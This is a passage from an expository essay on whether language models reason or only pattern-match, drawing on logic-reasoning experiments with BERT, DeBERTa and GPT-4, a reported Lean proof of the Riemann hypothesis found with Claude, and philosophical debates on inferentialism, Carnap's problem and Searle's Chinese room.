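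In its crude form, this view holds that language models store text and retrieve answers from it. The more serious version accepts that an answer may be new, but holds that the model reached it by matching patterns in its training text. Researchers can test this by checking whether scores stay high on new questions from the same source as the training questions, and fall when the source changes but the logic doesn't. A system that worked out what follows should do no worse on the changed questions, since the rules of logic are the same. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) adds that deduction leaves no room for errors. A shortcut that works 99 times in 100 is good enough for a spam filter, but one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

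### Two ways of sampling the same problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested the prediction on problems much simpler than ontologies. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and some rules, such as that anyone smart and cautious is sad. The question is whether another adjective follows. The rules have up to three conditions and contain no "or" and no negation. Forward chaining solves every such problem by applying each rule whose conditions hold, adding its conclusion to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears.

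The researchers generated problems in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The label-first method decides at random which adjectives will be true of Alice and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set. For each one, the researchers generated 560,000 problems and trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on most of them. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on problems that need different numbers of steps:

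| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT did almost perfectly on problems generated by the method it had trained on, but sometimes little better than chance on problems from the other method. Training on both kinds seemed to fix this. But a slight change to the label-first method, which gave conclusions more alternative proofs, then reduced accuracy on six-step problems to 55.2%.

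BERT had enough capacity to solve the problems, but training did not lead it to the correct procedure. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem of up to n − 2 steps if its weights have the right values. They also built the standard twelve-layer version by hand. Its first layer parses the problem, each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, and it made no mistakes on problems of up to ten steps.

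### Regularities that logic itself creates

Zhang and colleagues argue that at least some of the clues come from logic itself rather than from the people who generated the problems. Entailment is monotonic, which means an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove them. Problems with more rules will therefore have "yes" as the answer more often, unless someone deliberately compensates. In the rule-first set, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Randomly generated ontologies will contain the same clue.

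To test whether BERT used this clue, the researchers built a version of the rule-first set in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On six-step problems, the original BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A BERT trained on this balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original. This suggests that BERT had relied partly, but not entirely, on the number of rules.

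Removing several clues together soon requires generating many more problems than one keeps. Suppose that a share p of the problems with certain features have the answer "yes", where p is more than half. Balancing them requires equal numbers of "yes" and "no" problems, but only a share 1 − p are "no" problems, so one must generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as one keeps. In the rule-first set, p is 0.908 for problems with 15 facts, so the factor is about 5.5. For those whose average rule length also lies in a certain narrow range, p is 0.975 and the factor is 20. For those that also have exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and the factor is 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all the clues, since features can be combined without limit.

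The problem may be more manageable in practice. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) built pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. They took a provable problem, deleted rules or facts until the conclusion no longer followed, and added others to keep the counts about the same. They also did the reverse. This cut the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with how often the queried word appears from 0.431 to 0.078. When the network also learned to write out its steps, training on the pairs raised its accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on label-first problems, where it had to answer immediately. Vompa and Tammet caution that more complicated features still correlate with the answer.

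### The DELTA study

Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis knew of these results when they designed DELTA, a set of 384,000 questions about small ontologies (*Transformer-based Language Models for Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCQ*, 2024). ALCQ is a much richer language than DL-Lite. It has "and", "or", "not", ∃ and ∀, and it can express numerical limits, such as "teaches at most two courses".

A program randomly generated the ontologies, each with 3 to 14 general statements and 1 to 12 facts. The researchers used the reasoner HermiT to derive consequences, and templates to turn everything into English. For example, the fact (∃likes.(∀likes.Kind))(Bob) becomes "Bob likes someone that likes only kind people". Because the content is arbitrary, knowledge of the world doesn't help. The answer to a question is "true" if the statement follows from the ontology, "false" if it contradicts the ontology,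 and "unknown" if the ontology leaves it open. The depth of a question is roughly the number of statements that the shortest deduction needs, and ranges from 0, where the answer can be looked up, to 5.

Poulis and colleagues took equal numbers of true, false and unknown questions from every ontology, so no feature of the ontology alone, such as its number of lines, can predict the answer. Clues can remain in the question, or in how its wording relates to the ontology's, and the researchers checked some of these. The word "not" occurs in 52% of the true questions, 51% of the false ones and 47% of the unknown ones. False questions are a little shorter than true ones, averaging 9.0 words compared with 10.9.

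The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) DeBERTaV3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, on 70% of the questions. It scored 99.7% on questions held back for testing, where guessing would give 33.3%. Sentence complexity did not affect its score. To check that the model had not just learned patterns in the generator's output, the researchers made ∀ and "or" much more frequent in a new set of 1,200 questions, and it scored 99.6%. It also scored 94.0% on 1,500 questions about faults in fuel cells, which used vocabulary absent from the training set.

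A tendency to agree could explain the perfect scores in the DL-Lite study, but it cannot explain these scores. If these were this study's only results, they would be strong evidence for inferential competence.

### What broke when the questions changed

The researchers also tried the system on ProofWriter, an older set of questions that Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark generated in a similar way. The system answered 95.2% of questions correctly when the answer was "true" and 94.0% when it was "false", but only 50.8% when it was "unknown".

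Poulis and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is a difference in how the two datasets create questions whose answer is "unknown". For DELTA, they drew words at random from the whole vocabulary, so these questions often had little to do with the ontology. If an ontology mentions only Anne, Bob, red and green, the question might be whether Harry is furry. ProofWriter's unknown questions use words that appear in the text. The system may have learned to answer "unknown" when a question's words are missing from the ontology, which doesn't help with ProofWriter's unknown questions.

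Half of this rule is sound. If a consistent ontology never mentions furriness, it entails neither that Harry is furry nor that he isn't. The rule fails when an ontology contains the question's words but doesn't settle the answer. The researchers offer their explanation as an assumption. They could have tested it by writing new DELTA questions whose answer is "unknown", using each ontology's own words.

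The system must have learned more than word overlap, because it was good at distinguishing true questions from false ones, which word overlap doesn't do. It managed this even though ProofWriter contains kinds of statement that ALCQ lacks, such as "If Bob is blue then Erin is red". It seems to have been good at finding a deduction when there was one and much worse at recognising when there was none.

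A set of short handmade tests exposed a simpler failure. Given that Anne is red and green, the system correctly accepted that Anne is red and that Anne is green, but it returned "unknown" for the statement that Anne is red or green. It also returned "unknown" for the general statement that whoever is red and green is red or green, which is true in every interpretation because anything in both of two sets is in at least one of them. Anyone who knew the truth conditions of "and" and "or" could make this inference in one step.

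*Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Poulis and colleagues, lists other answers from the system that were just as uneven. The system did not infer that Anne is red and green from the separate sentences "Anne is red" and "Anne is green". But when told that anyone blue is red and that anyone blue is green, it inferred that anyone blue is red and green. The two inferences combine information in the same way, and someone with a general grasp of "and" would make both.

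The researchers report 24 correct answers out of 29, but the earlier version lists 32 questions, and nine of the system's answers differ from the answer key. Three of the nine concern counting, and the key may be wrong on those. One question is whether Anne likes more than two people, given the names of people she likes. The key gives "true" and the system answered "unknown". In OWL, two names can refer to the same person, so "unknown" is correct. The other six are clear errors, and five of them involve "and" or "or".

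The system may have learned its "or" errors from faulty training labels. Poulis and colleagues had a program list the consequences of each ontology. To make a question whose answer was "unknown", they generated a random statement that was consistent with the ontology and absent from the list. But every ontology has infinitely many consequences, so a finite list must leave some out. If it follows that Anne is red, for example, it also follows that she is red or green, that she is red or green or furry, and so on. Unless the researchers made a further check that they do not describe, they will have labelled some statements that do follow as "unknown", probably including statements weakened with "or". The test questions came from the same procedure, so repeating the mistake would have raised the system's score. Even so, this explanation would partly support the pattern-matching view, because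 the system would have reproduced the labels in its training data whether or not they agreed with the semantics.

### Symbols for names, and symbols for everything

Poulis and colleagues next rewrote the simpler test questions in two ways. The first version replaces the names with symbols and keeps the English grammar. The second also replaces the grammar with logical terminology. Here is one sentence in all three forms:

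| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | Maria supports less than one people that are confident or not persevering. |
| Symbols for names | a4 R8 less than one people that are C2 or not C8. |
| Logical terminology as well | (< 1 R8 . ((+ C2) or (not C8))) (a4) |

The system scored 95.3% when symbols replaced names and 58.5% when the sentences also used logical terminology. The 95.3% gives equal weight to seven categories, the unknown questions and the six depths. The system was again weakest on the unknown questions, at 84.1%. These make up a third of DELTA, so if the rewritten set kept that proportion, overall accuracy was nearer 93%. That is still high for a system that had never trained on such sentences, and it is evidence against the idea that the system depended on particular words.

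The drop to 58.5% is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning had not included this notation, and a person who reasons well in English would also fail a test in a notation that nobody had explained. The system got 58.3% of the look-up questions right but 68.2% of those at depth 3, although looking something up requires no inference. This suggests that it had trouble interpreting the notation, not just reasoning in it. The result shows that the system's skill was tied to English sentence forms, but not that it relied on surface regularities when it worked in English.

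### GPT-4 and the answer "unknown"

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them. On the version with logical terminology, GPT-4 averaged 20% across the seven question categories when given no examples. It correctly answered every question whose answer was "unknown", but only 0% to 4% of the questions at each depth from 1 to 5, so it must have answered "unknown" to almost everything. Always answering "unknown" would average 14%, since it would get only one of the seven categories right.

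Such an answer can mean either that the ontology leaves the question open, which is the meaning the researchers intended, or that the system cannot tell. A cautious reader faced with unexplained notation might well mean the second. GPT-4's score rose to 65% when the prompt included nine worked examples. Nine examples are far too few to teach a logic to someone who knows nothing about it, so they probably showed GPT-4 how to read the notation and when to commit to an answer. GPT-4 still answered only 46% of the questions at depth 5 correctly.

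In ordinary English, examples helped in the same way. GPT-4's score rose from 57% to 86% on questions at depth 1 and from 40% to 83% at depth 5, but fell from 98% to 92% on unknown questions.

All of these figures come from replies that the researchers capped at three tokens to keep them short. A token is a word or part of a word, so GPT-4 could state a verdict but could not write down any intermediate steps. Vompa and Tammet found that their networks could learn to answer problems of up to six steps directly about as well as by writing out the steps, but only when the networks were very deep, with up to 128 layers. On longer problems, writing out the steps remained better. GPT-4's results therefore show only what it could do without writing out its reasoning, whereas current systems normally work through such a problem before they answer.

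### What language models remember of ontologies

Researchers have also directly tested the crude version of the view, which says that language models copy. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the names of concepts from well-known ontologies and asked for each concept's code. In the Gene Ontology, for example, "kidney development" has the code GO:0001822. The number can't be worked out from the phrase, so a model can only give it from memory.

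GPT-4 memorized the most. It produced the correct code for 37.5% of the concepts in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and for 12.7% of those in the Gene Ontology. It did so for only 1.3% of the concepts in Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, and 0.7% of a sample from the general knowledge base Wikidata. Its accuracy on the Gene Ontology rose with how often a concept's name and code appear together on the Web. Across 50 groups of concepts sorted by this frequency, the rank correlation was 0.98, and GPT-4 made no mistakes in some of the most common groups. Its wrong answers were often codes that do not exist, including 30% of its wrong answers for ICD-10.

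Bombieri and colleagues infer that the systems learned the codes mainly from web pages that mention them, rather than from the ontologies' own files. If so, GPT-4 is unlikely to have answered questions about these ontologies by reciting them. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested only names and codes. A language model might have memorized that one concept falls under another without memorizing either code, a possibility they leave for future work. Poor recall of an ontology also doesn't rule out answers from general knowledge, since someone who knows medicine can say that pneumonia is a lung disease without having seen ICD-10. Neither recall of an ontology nor general knowledge would help in DELTA, because a program made up its ontologies.

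### Inferences longer than those in training

The best evidence against the pattern-matching view in the DELTA study, by Poulis and colleagues, is that versions of the system trained only on shallow questions also answered deeper ones accurately. The version trained up to depth 3 scored 99.5% at depth 4 and 98.5% at depth 5. Another version, trained on just 3,200 questions, all at depth 3, scored about 97.8% at depths 4 and 5. If the system had learned separate clues for three-step and five-step questions, it should have failed on the deeper ones. It seems to have learned steps that it could combine.

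The versions with less training weaken this reply a little. The one trained only on look-up questions scored 61.2% on the full range, and the one trained up to depth 2 scored 83.5% at depth 5. On a simpler part of the data, more training even seemed to hurt. The score at depth 5 fell from 66.0% with training up to depth 1 to 53.5% with training up to depth 2, then rose to 96.5% with training up to depth 3. One would not expect a system that repeatedly applies a learned rule to get worse after seeing longer examples. The ability to combine steps reliably appeared between training up to depth 2 and training up to depth 3. The test sentences also came from the same templates as the training sentences, so the experiment varied little besides the length of the reasoning.

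*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) reports a clearer case from a simpler task. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to follow chains of twelve items. It trained only on problems that needed at most four steps, but it solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven, with the same general procedure. Zhang and colleagues showed that training can fail to produce a correct procedure that the network can represent, and this experiment shows that training can also produce one if the data is right.

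Failure on changed data is not always a sign of shortcuts, either. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on problems like those of Zhang and colleagues and had them write out the forward chaining. The models did well until the researchers replaced the names with tokens that had never occurred in training. This failure looks like pattern matching, since changing the names does not change the logic.

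The researchers traced much of the failure to how the network represents tokens rather than how it reasons. The network stores each token as a list of numbers. Training pushes the lists of familiar tokens apart, but the lists of tokens that never occur in training drift together until they are nearly identical. A network given a rule with two such names can hardly distinguish them. When Lazić and colleagues kept the lists fixed at their random starting values, the systems could reason with names that had not appeared in training, though some needed a greater variety of names in training or an added mechanism for copying names from the problem.

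### A proof that was in no text

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859, so Claude could not have copied the proof.

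The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written programs checked its validity, and two of them come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compile and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

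This refutes the claim that language models can only copy, because Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. It also makes it hard to believe that surface regularities tightly limit how much correct reasoning a language model can produce. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, a 500-step proof would have less than a 1% chance of being error-free.

That calculation overstates the case somewhat, because Lean rejects invalid steps and a system working with it can try again. The finished proof doesn't show how often Claude was wrong. But rejecting a bad step is much easier than finding a good one, and blind trial and error would never complete a proof of this size. Alpöge provided some of the direction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him describing how he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the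 end.

Defenders of the pattern-matching view can answer that Claude chose its steps by recognising patterns from the proofs in its training text. That may be true, and mathematicians also learn from the proofs they read. But a pattern that leads to valid steps on a problem nobody had solved is not the kind of surface regularity that made BERT fail on label-first problems. If "pattern" includes valid forms of inference and good judgement about when to use them, the pattern-matching view is compatible with the claim that language models have inferential competence.

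The proof does not show whether this skill includes a grasp of truth conditions. Lean's checkers apply fixed rules without using an interpretation, as an ontology reasoner does. A valid proof doesn't show that whoever wrote it could find the extension of a concept in a small interpretation, or build a countermodel for a statement that doesn't follow, as DELTA's unknown questions require. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can be expected to do both, since mathematicians constantly use examples and counterexamples to decide what is worth trying to prove. But only testing Claude on these tasks could confirm that it can do them.

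## The view that mastering inference is grasping meaning

Inferentialists hold that the meaning of a word or sentence is its role in inference, so anyone who has mastered the role has grasped the meaning. If they are right, a language model understands an ontology if it always accepts what follows from it and always rejects what doesn't. The only open question is how much of this inferential competence a given model has.

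### Parrots, postage stamps and the word "and"

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars worked out an early version of this view, and Robert Brandom built a general theory of language on it. Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* starts from the role expressions play in reasoning and explains reference later. He gives the example of a parrot that says "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as a person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's colored". Crediting Sellars, Brandom holds that grasping a concept means being able to tell in practice "what follows from the applicability of a concept, and what it follows from".

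We could write the knowledge the parrot lacks as a small ontology: Scarlet ⊑ Red, Red ⊑ Coloured, Red ⊑ ¬Green. The third axiom, a negative inclusion, matters as much as the others. Brandom (2018) holds that understanding a claim includes knowing what is incompatible with it. By that standard, the language models that struggled with negative inclusions in the DL-Lite study had mastered only part of the terms' inferential role.

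Brandom also sees reasoning as a social practice in which people commit themselves to claims and answer for them. This divides his followers over language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore his theory as a framework for understanding these systems. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses it to deny that the models understand, because they lack normative statuses, such as being committed to a claim or entitled to it. Ontology tests could not settle this dispute, because they measure whether a model's answers are right, not whether the model can be answerable for them.

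William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, defends a version of the view designed for machines, which he calls syntactic semantics. Semantics relates symbols to things, and a computer seems to have only the symbols. Rapaport replies that if the computer also has internal representations of the things, the relation between a word and a thing becomes a relation between two of the computer's own symbols. For example, the interpretation I of the four-line ontology consists of the letters a, b and c and some sets of them, so a program that stores both I and the ontology can work out which lines are true in I using only symbols.

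Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply a similar idea, conceptual role theory, to language models. They were answering critics who say that a system trained only on text can't acquire meanings without contact with the things words refer to. The term "postage stamp" illustrates the theory. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or, among intelligent ants, consist of pheromones, so no list of physical features covers them all. Very roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered, so the meaning of the term depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

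Piantadosi and Hill call reference "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role", which matters for some words and not for others. On this view, a language model without senses would have partial meanings, as people did for "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Others think this gives reference too small a role, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) maintains that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a system trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

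The view is most convincing for logical words. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way, and they refer to Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic that defines such symbols purely by their behaviour. Let TRUE be the instruction "take the first of two things" and FALSE the instruction "take the second". To compute "p and q", apply p to the pair (q, p). If p is TRUE, the result is the first item, q. If p is FALSE, the result is the second item, p, which is FALSE. This matches the truth table for "and", although neither instruction refers to anything. Training might lead a neural network to internal states that interact in this way, and Piantadosi and Hill consider whether it does an empirical question.

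They also argue that because people's concepts shaped the text they wrote, a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text, as astronomers can infer the law of gravity from the moon's movements.

### Entailment in the statistics of text

That is only an analogy, but Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove a result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They consider a language model that has learned perfectly how likely people are to write any given text, and show that these probabilities determine which sentences entail which if the writers choose their sentences in certain ways.

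The simplest version assumes that a speaker is equally likely to pick any sentence they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), meaning that after saying x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

An example adapted from Merrill and colleagues illustrates this. John has zero, one, two or three cats, and each of these four worlds is equally likely. The speaker knows which world is the actual one and has only two sentences available, "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Stopping is also an option in every world.

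| John's cats | Options open to the speaker | "Two", then "one" | "Two" twice | "One" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | "one", stop | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | "one", "two", stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | "one", "two", stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Average over the worlds | | 1/18 | 1/18 | 17/144 |

With two cats, for instance, the speaker has three options at each turn, so any particular pair of sentences has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3. On average, "two" followed by "one" is as probable as "two" twice, so "at least two" entails "at least one". But "at least one" does not entail "at least two", because "one" followed by "two" has a probability of 1/18, or 8/144, while "one" twice has a probability of 17/144.

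The general proof works the same way. Every world in which x is true adds something to p(xx). It adds the same amount to p(xy) if y is also true there, and nothing otherwise. The two totals can therefore be equal only if no world makes x true and y false, that is, only if x entails y. In the second comparison, the world with one cat is the countermodel, and it alone produces the gap of 9/144 between the two probabilities.

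People don't talk like this, of course. They try to tell their listeners something new, and to be brief about it. Merrill and colleagues call speakers who do this Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice, and give a second equation for them:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The sign $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. Repeating a sentence to an attentive listener is redundant, so the two sides are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. The original paper states that this happens exactly when x entails y. In an erratum, Merrill and colleagues acknowledged that the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

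Counting sentences in a corpus would be an impractical way to use the equation. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. Their formula multiplies the requirement by 21 for each extra word, because a longer sentence is much less likely to appear. A language model might get around this, since it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. But the equation depends on p(yy), and people so rarely write the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make a language model's estimate of it accurate.

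Two years later, a partly different team (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried it in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They turned the equation into a score and calculated it from the probabilities that language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 assigned to pairs of sentences. They used four large collections of everyday sentence pairs and five smaller sets that each tested one construction. The score distinguished entailed sentences from others much better than chance, though far from perfectly. On the large collections, it worked better for language models that were better at predicting text.

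However, it worked in the opposite direction from the one expected. In theory, an entailed sentence should be an unusually unlikely continuation because it tells the listener nothing new, but on all four large collections it was unusually likely. The theory did better on the smaller sets, where pairs with "and" and "or" fit it, and pairs with numbers, such as "at least two of the crops failed" and "at least one of the crops failed", mostly did too. Sentences with "all" and "some" didn't, but there the rival sentence was a contradiction ("none of the crops failed"), which any kind of speaker would avoid. Contradictions don't explain the whole reversal, since the results were similar overall when the researchers left them out.

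The likely explanation is that people often write sentences that follow from what they have already written. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences entailed by the five before them. They found between 2 and 19 in every thousand, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one in 100,000. Some repeated a point for emphasis, as when a restaurant customer complains of a lemon in the beer and adds that it was "Not an orange- a lemon". Others summed up a review or stated the conclusion of an argument. Allowing for repetition alone did not restore the predicted direction. The researchers suspect that explanations and conclusions are responsible, but they have not shown this. They also say the language models may systematically misjudge the probabilities.

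For inferentialists, the theorem is more useful than the experiment. It rebuts the idea that text alone cannot contain information about what follows from what. It also blurs the distinction between learning semantics and learning patterns, because for these idealised speakers an entailment is equivalent to a pattern in the text. The experiment shows that real language models have picked up some of this information. But its score has to be read in one direction for "or" and in the opposite direction for most everyday sentences, so it provides a clue to entailment that falls well short of mastery.

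### Rules that also hold under the wrong meanings

Even complete mastery of inference might not fix what words mean, and for logical words there is a formal argument that it doesn't. Rudolf Carnap published the argument in 1943, in *Formalization of Logic*. Raatikainen (2008), in *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants*, revived it against the popular view that the rules of inference determine the meanings of "not", "or" and the other logical words. He complained that philosophers had almost entirely ignored it.

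A valuation assigns either true or false to every sentence of a language. A normal valuation follows the truth tables, so that "not p" is true exactly when p is false, and "p or q" is false exactly when both parts are. The rules of inference hold under a valuation if they never lead from true sentences to a false one. If the rules fixed the meanings of "not" and "or", they would hold only under normal valuations. But Carnap found two kinds of abnormal valuation under which they also hold.

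| Sentence | A normal valuation | Everything true | Only logical truths true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| not p | false | true | false |
| p or not p | true | true | true |
| p and not p | false | true | false |

If every sentence is true, no rule can lead to a false one. The last column counts a sentence as true only if it is a logical truth, meaning that logic alone can prove it. Whatever follows from logical truths is also a logical truth, so the rules still never lead from truth to falsehood. Yet p and "not p" are both false, while "p or not p" is true. So "or" and "not" no longer have their normal meanings, even though every inference is correct.

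The same thing can happen with an ontology. If we count a statement as true when the four lines about parents entail it and as false otherwise, then "Mary is a parent" and "Mary is not a parent" are both false, since the lines entail neither, but "Mary is a parent or not a parent" is true. A system that confused truth with entailment like this could still judge every entailment correctly. Checking that it also rejects inferences that don't follow, as any fair test must, would not expose the confusion, because it would get those right too.

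Raatikainen shows why we can't solve this problem by defining "A is false" as "not A" and adding the principle that a sentence is not both true and false. The added principle uses the word "not", whose meaning we were trying to fix.

### Letting the parts determine the whole

Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) reply in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* that abnormal valuations are not serious candidates for the meanings of a language. The best explanation of how speakers can understand endlessly many new sentences is that meanings are compositional. That is, the value of a complex sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they are put together.

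The valuation in the last column breaks this rule. Both p and "p and not p" are false, so their negations should have the same truth value. But "not p" is false, whereas "not (p and not p)" is true because it is a logical truth. "Or" breaks the rule too. Since p follows from "p or p", "p or p" must be false whenever p is. "p or not p" also has two false parts, but it is true.

Compositionality doesn't exclude the valuation that makes every sentence true, because under that valuation "not" turns true into true. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude it by requiring that the language contain at least one false sentence. They prove that, with these two assumptions, the classical rules allow "not", "and", "or" and "if" only their normal meanings.

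The meanings of "all" and "some" are harder to fix. Bonnay and Westerståhl show that, even with both assumptions, the rules allow "all" to mean "all the things in a certain group", as long as the group includes everything that has a name. This matters for ontologies, which often concern things without names. If "all" covered only the named objects a and b in the interpretation I, "all things are not childless" would be true there, although c is childless. To rule out such readings, they add a third assumption, that the meanings of logical words don't depend on which particular objects are involved.

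Del Valle-Inclan argues in *Carnap's Problem, Definability, and Compositionality* that this still isn't enough. Suppose a language's only predicate, P, happens to be true of everything. Every condition the language can express then applies to everything or to nothing, so "all" could mean "some" without changing any sentence's truth value. Bonnay and Westerståhl avoid such cases only by assuming a richer language.

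Del Valle-Inclan's own remedy is to require that valid inferences preserve truth however the non-logical words are reinterpreted. This rules out reading "all" as "some". Suppose P is true of only one of two objects. On that reading, "all things are P" is true, but the inference to "c is P" fails when c names the other object.

This remedy suits description logics, where entailment never depends on what the names stand for. But it weakens the inferentialist's position, because someone who can ask whether an inference would still hold if its words were reinterpreted is already doing much of what grasping truth conditions involves. The meaning of "all" then comes from that ability as well as from inference.

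### Rules for saying no

The other main reply adds rules for a second kind of act. Timothy Smiley proposed it in 1996, and Ian Rumfitt developed it in 2000. Ordinary rules deal only with assertions, but speakers also reject things, as when someone asks "Is it warm?" and gets the answer "No". Incurvati and Smith (2009), in *Rejection and valuations*, write +P for asserting P and −P for rejecting it. An assertion is correct if its content is true, and a rejection is correct if its content is false. The rules for "not" then connect the two acts:

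- from −P, infer +(not P)
- from +(not P), infer −P

Both abnormal valuations in the table break these rules. If everything is true, +(not P) is correct but −P is incorrect, so the second rule fails. If only logical truths are true, p is false, so −p is correct. The first rule then gives +(not p), which is incorrect because "not p" is also false.

This may only move the problem, since Julien Murzi and Ole Hjortland object that one could imagine a valuation on which every assertion and every rejection is correct. Incurvati and Smith answer that the rules apply to people who already use the two signs for asserting and rejecting, and nobody can correctly assert and reject the same content. Their answer works if rejecting a claim is a different act from asserting its negation. *Weak Rejection* recounts that Gottlob Frege considered this distinction superfluous. The leading idea of the proposal's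 defenders, in the words of *The revival of rejective negation*, is that a grasp of the distinction between assent and dissent "is prior to our understanding of negation".

Bonnay and Westerståhl side with the doubters and suspect that such rules take an understanding of negation for granted. They cite the logician Alonzo Church, who called Carnap's own stronger rules "a concealed use of semantics" in a review of Carnap's book. The charge seems partly fair, because every solution adds either a principle about meaning or a second kind of act to the familiar rules about what follows from what. Inferentialists can accept the addition, since Brandom always counted incompatibility as part of a claim's role, but then they can't say that a perfect record on entailment questions is enough by itself to show a grasp of meaning.

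Language models have more to learn from than rules of inference. Their training text is full of people disagreeing, correcting each other and describing particular situations in which a claim is true or false. So Carnap's problem limits what their scores can prove, but it doesn't show that they lack the normal meanings of "not" and "or". Even the DELTA questions can't settle whether a model has those meanings, because their "false" also depends on what the ontology entails. A system that mistook truth for entailment would go wrong only when asked about a single interpretation such as K, in which "Mary is not a parent" is true whether or not the ontology entails it.

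## The view that formal reasoning cannot fix what names refer to

Carnap's problem concerns logical words such as "not" and "or". Concept names such as "Dog" raise a different problem, because a system could draw every correct inference with the name without knowing that it has anything to do with dogs. Several philosophers and linguists conclude that skill with symbols alone, including the skill at inference that inferentialists emphasize, never gives a system the symbols' meaning. On this view, a language model could get a perfect score on every ontology test without understanding any of it.

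### Arguments from symbols alone

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in a locked room, where he is handed papers with Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back, by their shapes alone. Unknown to him, the papers contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either and that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

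Searle's argument was about inference from the start. He was criticising a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that could answer questions about things a story did not state, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

Some of Searle's critics replied that he is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a part of him now does, he answers that this part knows only which squiggle follows which, and doesn't know that the word for hamburgers refers to hamburgers. This answer is about reference, and it leaves open whether someone who had memorised such rules might grasp something else,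 such as which statements imply which others.

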